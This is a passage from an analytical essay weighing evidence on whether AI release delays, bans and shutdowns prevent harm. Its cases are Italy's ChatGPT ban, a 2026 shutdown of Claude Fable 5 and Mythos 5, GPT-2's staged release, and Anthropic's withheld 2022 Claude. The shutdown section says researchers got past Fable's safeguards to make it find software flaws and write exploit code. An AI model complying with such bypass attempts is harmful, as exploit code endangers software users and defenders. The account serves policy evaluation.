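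The same two economists later replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which uses data on more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison countries and measures output more broadly. This time they found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output over the first four working days, except that Italians closed fewer issues (bug reports and other tasks on a project's list). Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to do some productive work in the first two working days. The economists suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these users down, though they can't rule out that it had merely been distracting them.

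Bonabi and colleagues studied the same ban and found the opposite for beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including eight before the ban and four after it. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban, and by 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. More experienced users showed no significant change.

| Study of the ban | Comparison countries | Time after the ban began | Overall output | Less experienced users |
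|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | 5 working days | Releases halved for 2 days, in one group | Not the main comparison |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days | No significant change | Up about 10% for 2 days |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | France, Portugal | 8 weeks | Down 6.4% during the ban | Down 15.2% during the ban |

The length of time the data cover may explain part of the disagreement, as it did for Sweden. Bonabi and colleagues argue that programmers work in cycles of design, writing and testing, and that a few days are too short to see the effect. But they also measured output differently and used a different cutoff between beginners and experts, so it is hard to say which choice matters most.

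The estimated effect of the ban depends heavily on which earlier weeks serve as the baseline. The paper cites the lack of any significant difference between the last week before the ban and the weeks before it as support for parallel trends. Yet eight and seven weeks before the ban, Italian output was 6% to 7% higher, relative to the other countries, than in that last week. Those differences are about as large as the estimated effect of the ban. A rough recalculation from the weekly figures gives the published 6.4% fall when the baseline is all eight earlier weeks, but only about 4% when it is the last four. A slow relative decline in Italy that began before the ban could account for the difference.

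The sample of 88,022 people is also less informative than it looks, because the Italian authority banned ChatGPT for the whole country at once. Anything else that happened in Italy that month, such as a public holiday or a large employer's deadline, would have affected many Italian users together. Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for working days, but they calculated their margins of error as if each user were a separate case. With only three countries to compare, ranking them as in the tobacco study could not give a placebo probability below 1/3. Kreitmeir and Raschky partly addressed this problem in 2024 by testing two placebo dates, the week before the ban and the week before Easter in 2022, and found nothing resembling their main result for either.

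Many Italians also got around the ban. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky used a generalised form of synthetic control to compare Italy with other EU countries. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day, and averaged about 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entry points to the anonymity network Tor, rose by roughly a tenth, while ordinary Tor connections hardly changed. The economists think releases dropped briefly because people spent time looking for ways around the ban.

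In the later study, Bonabi and colleagues checked whether evasion had affected their results by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people had got round the ban. But the search data suggest that people started doing so on the first working day. If many of the Italians in the sample still had access to ChatGPT, the effect on those who lost it was larger than 6.4%.

None of these three papers measured safety. The authority had acted to protect personal data, but the economists counted code, comments and newly learned programming languages, so their results don't show whether the ban prevented any privacy violations. The ban is also an imperfect guide to what a developer's own delay would do. Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a server in another country, which isn't possible with a model that hasn't been released anywhere. People who used ChatGPT every day also had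 to change how they worked when they lost it, whereas delaying a new model doesn't take away a tool people already use.

### The June 2026 shutdown

The American interruption was shorter but covered the whole world. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that three days later the US government placed export controls on both, citing national security, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut out everyone.

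The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable returned on 1 July after a 19-day absence.

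Anthropic disputes that there was much danger to remove. It says several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Mowshowitz (2026) made a similar argument in *AI #173* on the seventh day of the shutdown. He described the technique as little more than asking Fable to fix some code, and thought nobody could block it without also making the model worse at programming.

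If the other models were adequate substitutes, the shutdown took little away from attackers. But Anthropic has an interest in saying they were, and its comparison covers only the weaknesses in Amazon's report. The company describes the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than almost any human expert. The shutdown might have been valuable if somebody had been about to find a more powerful way past the safeguards. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no technique that unlocked a wide range of harmful abilities.

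During the 19 days, Anthropic did train a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Mowshowitz was therefore too pessimistic about blocking it, but he was right that doing so would have a drawback, because the classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. But Anthropic could have trained the same classifier with the model still on sale, so the shutdown deserves little credit for it.

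Yining Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, measured how the shutdown affected programmers. Hua compared 297 GitHub users who had tried Fable in its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. The outcome was the share of proposed code changes that were merged (accepted into a project) within seven days. Hua averaged this share over the two periods when Fable was available, before and after the shutdown, and subtracted the share during the shutdown, adjusting for differences between people and between days.

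Access to Fable raised the share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the data are compatible with no effect or with a gain of up to about four points. Fable had scored almost 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard test of programming ability, but that large gain on the test came with at most a small gain in this record of everyday work.

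The timing makes the comparison fairly convincing. Hua points out that any other cause would have had to affect only Fable's users, start on 12 June and stop on 1 July. As a placebo test, the study also compares the weeks before Fable's release with the shutdown. Nobody had the model in either period, so the groups should have moved together. The difference between them was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. This is consistent with parallel trends, but the difference is larger than the effect Hua was looking for, so the method couldn't have detected a change of a point or two.

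Interference is a smaller concern here than between developers, though it isn't absent. During the shutdown, Opus 4.8 produced three-quarters of the Fable users' labelled code changes, and the extra demand could have slowed that model for the comparison group. Hua argues that any slowdown would have affected both groups alike and so cancelled out. The comparison also understates Fable's effect on those who used it, because many people didn't return to it after the shutdown. Fable accounted for 82% of the group's labelled changes in its first three days, under 1% during the shutdown and 27% afterwards. The estimated gain for a change made with Fable was 2.7 points, which was again not statistically significant.

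The outcome had little room to improve in any case, because these users already got about 93% of their changes merged within a week before Fable existed. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the person who proposed a change also merged it 95% of the time, usually within half an hour. We can therefore infer from a merge that a programmer was satisfied, but not whether a better model saved an afternoon or made the code more secure.

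Hua's study is useful evidence about the harm the shutdown caused, which seems to have been small for this group and this kind of work. That weakens the argument that even a short interruption does serious economic damage. However, the shutdown came only three days after the release, before many people could have come to depend on the model. Withdrawing a tool after a year might cause far more disruption.

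Neither Hua's study nor Anthropic's account of the shutdown includes a measurement of safety. Weidinger and colleagues define safety evaluation as assessing risks of harm, or actual effects on people and wider systems. Hua also counted failed automated checks around several model upgrades, and changes that programmers later reversed, but these indicate faulty code, not attacks. Anthropic's account gives test results for its classifier but no estimate of how many attacks the shutdown prevented.

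Such an estimate would be hard to make even with good data on attacks. Everyone lost access to Fable on the same evening, so no country still had it to serve as a comparison. Comparing the number of attacks before and after that evening would not help much either, because the model had been out for only three days.

The return of Mythos is more promising because some American organisations regained access on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones, four days later. An evaluator could compare how many serious flaws each group found and repaired in the weeks around that date. The government chose which organisations went first, perhaps because they were the best prepared, so the evaluator would need to check that the two groups had been finding flaws at a similar pace before 12 June. A difference after 26 June would show how much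 the shutdown had hindered defenders, but not whether it had also prevented attacks on them.

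## Did the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 prevent harm?

GPT-2 is a good case for trying these methods because OpenAI published its reasons at each stage and more than seven years have passed since. The model predicted the next word of a text well enough to continue an invented news story for a page or more. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but at first released only a small version.

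OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway, but hoped that few would do so at first, leaving time to discuss how to publish such systems. In the announcement, which Dario Amodei and six others signed, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

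The plan to publish larger versions one at a time came only in May. A version's size is its number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published | Share of full size |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

The natural alternative for comparison is that OpenAI published everything on 14 February, as most researchers in the field would have expected.

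### What OpenAI measured between the stages

OpenAI gave four research organisations private access to the full model. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed its writing. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen the samples, as a propagandist probably would. The Cornell researchers wrote for Brookings that readers often noticed factual or grammatical mistakes and believed the story anyway.

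By November, Cornell had scored the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2 out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model. On these figures, about three-quarters of the gain over the 355-million version was already public in August, which limits how much harm the last stage of the delay could have prevented. But the scores measure only how convincing a text is, and a spammer who wants thousands of messages also cares how many attempts it takes to get a convincing one.

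A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on a smaller collection of texts) and got it to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism. This showed that extremists could use the model in this way, but not that any had.

OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. Because people wrote most of the text online in 2019, a detector with that accuracy could still be wrong about most of the posts it flagged. If GPT-2 wrote 1% of 100,000 posts, a detector that caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the human posts would flag 950 generated posts and 4,950 human ones, so 84% of the flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. At 99.9%, only 9% of the flagged posts in this example would be human-written.

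None of these tests required OpenAI to publish the smaller versions, since the testers had the full model. The public stages gave OpenAI a chance to see how the public used weaker versions before it released the full model.

OpenAI's staff looked for misuse by reading forums and chat groups where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, reports that they found a lot of talk about misuse after the February announcement, then fewer experiments and "no successful deployments". Government-backed hackers seldom discuss their plans in the open, so OpenAI also asked professional threat analysts, who had seen no change in those groups' operations. In November 2019 OpenAI said it had found "no strong evidence of misuse".

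This kind of monitoring finds people who talk, but it would miss anyone who quietly downloaded a model and posted its text under invented names. The detector was too inaccurate to catch them. In late October 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments and sent them to a US government website collecting views on changes to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments it received, and people who later tried to tell them from genuine ones did no better than chance. Weiss withdrew the comments and explained what he had done. Someone who meant harm would not have done so, and OpenAI's monitors might never have found out about the comments.

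### Why so little misuse appeared

Three explanations fit the lack of reported misuse of GPT-2 in 2019: the staged release might have held misuse back, the model might have been too weak to be worth misusing, or people might have misused it unnoticed. The same ambiguity usually arises when no harm is seen after a precaution. The explanations differ in what we would expect to have happened once anyone could download the full model.

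If the delay was holding back people who were ready to misuse GPT-2, misuse should have risen after the full model was released in November 2019. The GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020, reports no such rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three explanations for the lack of observed misuse before the full release start out equally likely: the delay held misuse back, the model was too weak, or misuse went unseen. Suppose also that the chance of seeing no rise afterward is 20% under the first explanation, 90% under the second and 80% under the third. The probabilities of the three explanations then become about 11%, 47% and 42%. The evidence counts heavily against the first explanation but barely separates the other two.

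The delay could still have prevented harm after the full release if defenders had used it to build lasting protection, but the poor detector makes this unlikely. OpenAI had borrowed "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first, so that the maker can repair it before the public learns of it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) argues that the benefits of that practice don't automatically carry over to AI research. In nine months, nobody could have fixed readers' willingness to believe a well-written article. Anthropic's later decision to give cyber defenders early access to Mythos fits the analogy better, because the defenders had software to repair.

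The later misuse of stronger models supports the explanation that GPT-2 was too weak. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 375* (2024) that every misuse on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly with much better systems released much later. He thinks OpenAI had pictured misusers as skilled as itself, whereas abuse became common only once the tools were very easy to use. The threat analysts had given a similar reason in 2020. Nobody had convincingly shown that language models were much better than existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling their output were still crude.

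Some misuse surely went unseen, as the Idaho comments suggest. But a large campaign is harder to hide for years, and Clark's retrospective mentions none that used GPT-2. Clark had signed the announcement and so had some incentive to defend the decision, which makes his admission that the danger was further away than he had thought more credible than praise would have been.

### How long the delay lasted

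A developer can hold back only its own copy of a model. The delay that matters for misuse ends when anyone can download something about as good:

delay obtained = earliest date of (own release, leak, replica or equivalent rival) − date of release without the delay

A replica of GPT-2 came before OpenAI's release of the full model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, made the earliest serious attempt, which he describes in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He had never worked with this type of model. He spent about 200 hours on the project and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in roughly a week on computers that Google lent him for free. He planned to publish it on 1 July 2019 unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

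Discussions with other people, including OpenAI's staff, persuaded Leahy to hold back his copy of GPT-2. They also helped him find that it was much worse than the original. In an *Addendum*, he gives its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as 43.8 on one standard test, compared with 18.7 for GPT-2, and 109 on another, compared with 8.6. Leahy doubted that his copy was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest version. His decision to hold it back was a success for OpenAI's approach, but it probably prevented no harm.

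On 22 August, two days after the third stage of OpenAI's release, two master's students at Brown University published a better copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report perplexities similar to the original's on most tests. The students had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and Google again provided the computing, worth about $50,000.

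The public therefore waited about six months after the announcement for a model of GPT-2's full strength, instead of the nearly nine months OpenAI took to release its own. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August, but it kept to its schedule to provide a test case of a complete staged release.

Technical difficulty alone does not explain the six-month delay. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size version. Some may have kept theirs private for commercial reasons, but Leahy, at least, withheld his because of the debate OpenAI had started.

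Keeping a model like GPT-2 out of public hands for much longer would have been hard. Clark estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 in 2024, a 200-fold fall that works out to a halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, the price of building a copy would more than halve during a delay as long as OpenAI's.

### Two releases that leaked

Stability AI and Meta got far shorter delays because someone leaked their models' weights. The Stable Diffusion leak, described earlier, left Stability AI with a delay of only 12 days. But the leak can only have cut off the end of a delay that was planned to be short, because the company had always meant to publish the weights and did so itself in the same month, August 2022.

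A longer delay might have been more useful for Stable Diffusion than it was for GPT-2, because there was more misuse to prevent. Clark observes that abuse of synthetic images rose when easy tools such as Stable Diffusion arrived. In November 2022 Stability AI released a second version, after filtering sexual images out of the training data. By then the first version was on many computers, and the company could not recall it. If the company had waited three more months before the first release, the filtered version could have been the first one people received, provided no rival release or leak came sooner.

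Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, was closer to a true restriction. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to approved researchers. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 087*, the developer Shivanshu Purohit recalls that people with an academic e-mail address could get access, and that someone then shared the files by torrent, which let anyone download them. The leak came about a week after the announcement.

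| Model | Who had the full weights during the delay | What ended the delay | Delay obtained |
|---|---|---|---:|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI and selected partners | A replica | About 6 months |
| Stable Diffusion | Stability AI and approved researchers | A leak | 12 days |
| LLaMA | Meta and approved researchers | A leak | About 1 week |

The number of people holding the weights probably explains much of the difference. If each recipient independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking them (an invented figure), the chance of a leak would be 0.4% with four recipients and 63% with a thousand. Giving many researchers access makes outside study easier but makes the delay much less likely to last. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers and gives nobody the weights avoids the risk of recipients leaking them, but outsiders can study less.

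### Practice, research time and imitation

Supporters of the staged release have mostly defended it for its indirect effects. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Clark said that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Like a fire drill, such practice could be valuable even if GPT-2 was harmless.

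It's hard to show that staging GPT-2's release improved OpenAI's later decisions. From June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through its own servers, where it could monitor customers' use and cut them off, instead of releasing progressively larger versions. OpenAI later wrote that misuse of this service often differed from what it had feared most. It had focused on disinformation, but found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. That suggests staff learned more about misuse from running a service than from reading forums in 2019, though the GPT-2 experience may have been one reason they chose a service.

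The people involved disagree about the lesson. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the GPT-2 release as an example of "outsized caution" from a time when the company expected AI to become world-changing in one sudden leap. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* preserves a harsher wording, "disproportionate". Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected this account. Nolan's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025) quotes him as saying that none of the caution was based on expecting a sudden leap, and that the gradual release foreshadowed the company's current practice of releasing models and learning from their use.

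The 2019 documents support Brundage on the motive. The February announcement cites specific misuses of text as the reason for the decision and doesn't mention a sudden leap. The documents don't settle whether OpenAI would have released later models differently without GPT-2. Both sides have a stake in the answer, because OpenAI was defending faster releases in 2025 and Brundage was defending his own work.

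There is better evidence that other developers copied OpenAI. Grover's developers at first kept its largest versions private, and Hugging Face, which had built a chatbot on GPT-2, decided not to release its large model. OpenAI reported that both groups explicitly adopted a similar approach. The evidence is nearly conclusive for AI21 Labs, which published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and justified the size by pointing to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

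Others rejected the norm, and OpenAI's caution may have provoked some of them. Clark suspects that fewer people would have built copies if OpenAI had published the model, because fewer would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The Brown team's subtitle, *We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, fits his suspicion, and so does their argument that OpenAI's strategy depended on replication being difficult. But the students also wanted a model that others could build on, and an open release would have made GPT-2 available to everyone in February. The backlash shortened the delay, but it didn't make misuse easier than an immediate release would have.

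*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that most of the researchers surveyed supported reviewing the ethical implications of machine-learning work before publication. The paper uses GPT-2 as its main example of the controversy over this issue, but without a similar survey from before February 2019, we can't tell whether GPT-2 changed researchers' opinions.

### Hype and closed science

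Many researchers thought that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the release strategy fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. The digital rights group EFF said that, whether or not it was right to withhold the model, OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. Clark later conceded that OpenAI should have done more to justify each claim. It had tested how the model's fake news compared with real news, he wrote, but had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

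Publicity also had a direct downside. The GPT-3 paper found that discussion of misuse followed media coverage of language models. OpenAI had decided both to withhold the weights and to explain why publicly, and the second decision may have created some of the interest in misuse that its monitors then recorded. A quieter release of the small version, with a private warning to social media companies, might have kept the benefits of delay while attracting less of this attention, but it would also have produced less of the public debate that OpenAI wanted.

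Critics of closed science complained that outsiders could neither check OpenAI's results nor build on the full model. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises a case study that mentions a doctor at Imperial College London who adapted GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts within 24 hours of its release, and could have done so months earlier. Useful work continued with the smaller versions, though, and by July programmers were using one to complete code.

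Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, objected that withholding the model slowed defences more than it slowed replication. He relied on a finding from *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), the paper on the text generator Grover. The best detectors built on other models could tell Grover's articles from human ones 73% of the time, while a detector built on Grover was right 92% of the time. If defenders need a generator to detect its output, withholding it from them is a mistake.

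OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 weakens that argument. OpenAI built the detector with the 95% detection rate by training RoBERTa, a different and smaller language model, on examples of GPT-2's writing. In May, it had published a large collection of such examples from all four sizes of GPT-2. Detection researchers therefore had much of what they needed without the full model's weights, though they couldn't study how fine-tuning that model would help a forger evade detection.

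Others defended the decision based on the evidence available at the time. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth. Jeremy Howard set out the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) the day after the announcement, but even he didn't claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

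That uncertainty makes the delay look reasonable. Nobody had seen a text generator this good, publishing the weights was irreversible, and waiting a few months had few downsides. It became clear only later, partly through the monitoring, that GPT-2 was a weak tool for misuse. OpenAI deserves more criticism for the confidence of its public warnings than for the delay, because it could have run the missing experiments before February.

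### The verdict on each claimed effect

| Claimed effect | Verdict | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the full-strength model from the public | Yes, for about six months | Strong: the dates are known |
| Prevented serious misuse | Probably very little | Moderate: no rise after full release, but monitoring was patchy |
| Gave researchers time to prepare defences | Some useful work, no adequate defence | Moderate: detection stayed too inaccurate for use on its own |
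| Improved OpenAI's later decisions | Possible | Weak: mostly the word of people with a stake |
| Persuaded other developers to hold back | Yes, in 2019 | Strong for a few groups, weak for any lasting norm |
| Provoked others to build and publish copies | Likely in some cases | Moderate: Clark's suspicion fits the Brown team's stated reasons |
| Held back useful research | Yes, slightly | Moderate: smaller versions and sample texts were available |

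## Did holding back Claude in 2022, or launching ChatGPT, make AI safer?

GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage no matter when OpenAI released it. By 2022 language models could hold a convincing conversation, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had working chatbots. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude, while OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in about two weeks. Defenders of each choice say it made AI safer.

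Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026, as NDTV reported, that Anthropic held Claude back because it feared a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He said Anthropic waited until another company had started the race anyway, and "probably the world gained a few months".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022, months before ChatGPT | Anthropic trains the first version of Claude and holds it back |
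| August 2022 | OpenAI begins preparing GPT-4 for launch |
| Mid-November 2022 | OpenAI's executives tell staff to release a chatbot in two weeks |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT, which runs on an older model |
| December 2022 | Google declares a "code red" over ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, Anthropic releases Claude and Google launches its chatbot Bard |

Roose (2023), who spent several weeks at Anthropic, gives another reason besides Amodei's. He writes in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* that employees had feared people would misuse the model. Both worries could have been real, and the motive doesn't affect how many months the wait gained.

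### How many months the wait gained

As with GPT-2, the delay stopped mattering once people could get something comparable elsewhere, which happened when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. The public had waited five months if Anthropic could have released Claude at the start of July, or three if it would have needed until September to get ready. Either figure fits Amodei's estimate. Waiting until March 2023 may have improved Claude, but the race had already begun by then.

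It is less clear that an earlier Claude would have started the race, because new chatbots often failed. Roose (2023) recalls in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* that Meta's BlenderBot had failed to catch on a few months earlier, and that Meta took down another model, Galactica, after three days. Some OpenAI staff thought ChatGPT would seem boring. Anthropic was also much less well known than OpenAI, and it was still finishing a ChatGPT-style interface for Claude in the summer of 2023.

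On the other hand, ChatGPT's success didn't require a breakthrough. OpenAI's customers could already use the kind of model it ran on, and the main change was that anyone could now talk to it for free. Releasing Claude earlier might have had the same effect. Someone who thinks an early Claude had a 50% chance of starting the race four months sooner should estimate that holding it back delayed the race by two months on average.

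Holding back Claude could not have prevented the race, because OpenAI was going to launch a chatbot anyway. Roose's sources said OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 and a few chatbots in early 2023. *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a June 2026 Reuters report in Daily Sabah, adds that OpenAI officials had considered March 2023 for the launch of a chat-based assistant.

### Did rumours of Claude hasten ChatGPT?

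Some people suspect that Claude sped up the race even though Anthropic withheld it. This was guesswork when it came up on AI safety forums, and one person who thought it the best explanation gave it only about a 30% chance. The Reuters report has since provided some evidence from four people, who said that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022 and that Altman immediately ordered staff to get a competing product ready as fast as possible.

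This account passes a hoop test, since the rumours came before the order. It also fits what Roose's sources told him within three months of the launch, that some executives feared rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4. But his sources named no rival, and they gave another reason for the rush, to collect feedback that would improve the new model. Reuters published its account more than three years later, when the two companies were openly hostile and racing to go public. People's memories of why they acted can change a lot in that time. A message from Altman in November 2022 that mentioned Claude would be a smoking gun, but neither article quotes one.

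Suppose we start from the forum estimate of 30% and think the Reuters testimony is four times as likely if the story is true as if it is false. The probability then rises to about 63%. If the four sources were partly repeating one another, so that the testimony is only twice as likely, the probability rises to 46%. The claim is therefore still a conjecture, though much better supported than before.

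If it is true, whether Anthropic slowed the race depends on what would have happened otherwise. The table assumes that the race starts when the first popular chatbot appears.

| What Anthropic could have done instead | When the race would have started | Effect of what Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Release Claude in July 2022, with ChatGPT's success | July 2022 | Start delayed by 5 months |
| Release Claude in July 2022, with BlenderBot's success | About when it did | Little or none |
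| Never build Claude, or keep it completely secret | March 2023 | Start brought forward by 3½ months |

The last row is the most speculative. Another rival's chatbot might have alarmed OpenAI a few weeks later, in which case the rumours made little difference. Even if Claude was the trigger, OpenAI's executives could have kept to their plan instead of launching.

A developer can reveal its progress even when it is trying to warn people. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that privately learns how far its research has advanced and whether it has uncovered a hazard. The laboratory can publish proof of the hazard without disclosing its progress. But hazards tend to come with progress, so rivals who read the warning infer that the laboratory is ahead and may speed up their own work. In 2022, OpenAI apparently learned of Anthropic's progress through rumour, without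 a public warning.

### A sacrifice as a signal

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) give the best-known defence of Anthropic's wait in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The report studies costly signals, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it doesn't keep its word. Any company can say it cares about safety, so giving up money is more convincing evidence that it does.

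They distinguish four kinds of cost. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or sink costs at the start, for example by building test facilities. It can also accept instalment costs, which it pays later, or reducible costs, which it pays first but may recover. They class the Claude delay as an instalment cost because Anthropic gave up future revenue that it could not expect to recover. In their view, the company showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's launch appeared to spur.

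Holding back Claude looks like a larger sacrifice now than it did in 2022. Amodei says that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI, but nobody knew then that there was a lead to give up. The night before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that it would get "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes". Anthropic deserves credit for the revenue it could have expected to lose, which was probably much less than it did lose.

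The signal also had a limited audience. OpenAI apparently heard about the chatbot but not why Anthropic was withholding it. *Decoding Intentions* came out almost a year after ChatGPT, too late for the example to prevent the first rush. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so the comparison wasn't advertising by a competitor.

### What ChatGPT did to rivals

The evidence about ChatGPT's launch is better. Google responded by declaring a "code red" and fast-tracking many of its AI products. According to Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, competitors tried to speed up or get around their internal safety and ethics reviews, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through faster. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) concludes that worries about safety "were not ignored, but they were shunted aside", in a passage reprinted by *Cage match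 in Valley 2 Google suits up* (2023).

This timing is hard to explain without ChatGPT. Google already had the staff and the technology, and it changed its review process within months of a competitor's success. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, called the result a race to the bottom.

An experiment with human players suggests why Google might have reacted this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. We can't infer from a game how Google's managers think, but the pattern fits, since ChatGPT put a company that had been cautious in second place.

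OpenAI has since come under competitive pressure from Google. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, notes that Altman declared the "code red" three years after ChatGPT had caused similar alarm at Google.

None of this shows how much harm the shortened reviews caused. To estimate that, an evaluator would need to know which flaws Google's old process would have caught and how many of them reached the public. Only the effect on safety practices is known, so the consequences for users have to be inferred.

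### The case for launching early

Supporters of early release argue that developers learn from real use, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. OpenAI's executives expected feedback on the old model to improve the new one, and the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report published with GPT-4, confirms that it did. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on requests from its users, and collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false. Together with answers that GPT-4 generated and corrected itself, these data raised accuracy on tests of truthfulness to about 60%, compared with 30% for an earlier version.

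A private trial might have provided part of that gain while exposing fewer people to the chatbot's mistakes. But ChatGPT had more than a million users in its first five days, and they soon found ways around its safety features that a few hundred testers could easily have missed. It was better to discover those weaknesses in GPT-3.5 than to discover them first in GPT-4.

Early release may also spare the public a bigger shock later. People got a chatbot based on an older model in November and a considerably stronger one in March. Schools, for example, had a few months to respond to the first before the second arrived. Without the early release, people would have gotten the stronger model first. The argument is reasonable, although ChatGPT was itself a shock, even inside OpenAI.

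The third benefit is political attention. The White House invited AI executives to a meeting in May 2023 and later obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies, and Britain held an international summit that November. These steps might have taken much longer if companies had not released chatbots to the public.

But if ChatGPT had not launched in November, it would probably have launched in March with GPT-4, which would also have attracted plenty of attention. The early launch therefore brought the political response forward by about three and a half months at most, and the commercial race by about as much. Whether that improved safety depends on who made better use of the extra time. Google launched a rival chatbot within four months, while governments were still mostly holding meetings and collecting promises. So the launch probably shortened the time available for safety work more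 than it helped governments prepare, though the lessons for GPT-4 were a benefit.

### GPT-4's delay and the forecasts that nobody can score

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-4 than with ChatGPT, which it was rushing out during the same period. It began preparing the GPT-4 launch in early August 2022, released the model on 14 March 2023, and says it spent six months of that time on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. One reason it gave was to avoid accelerating the race.

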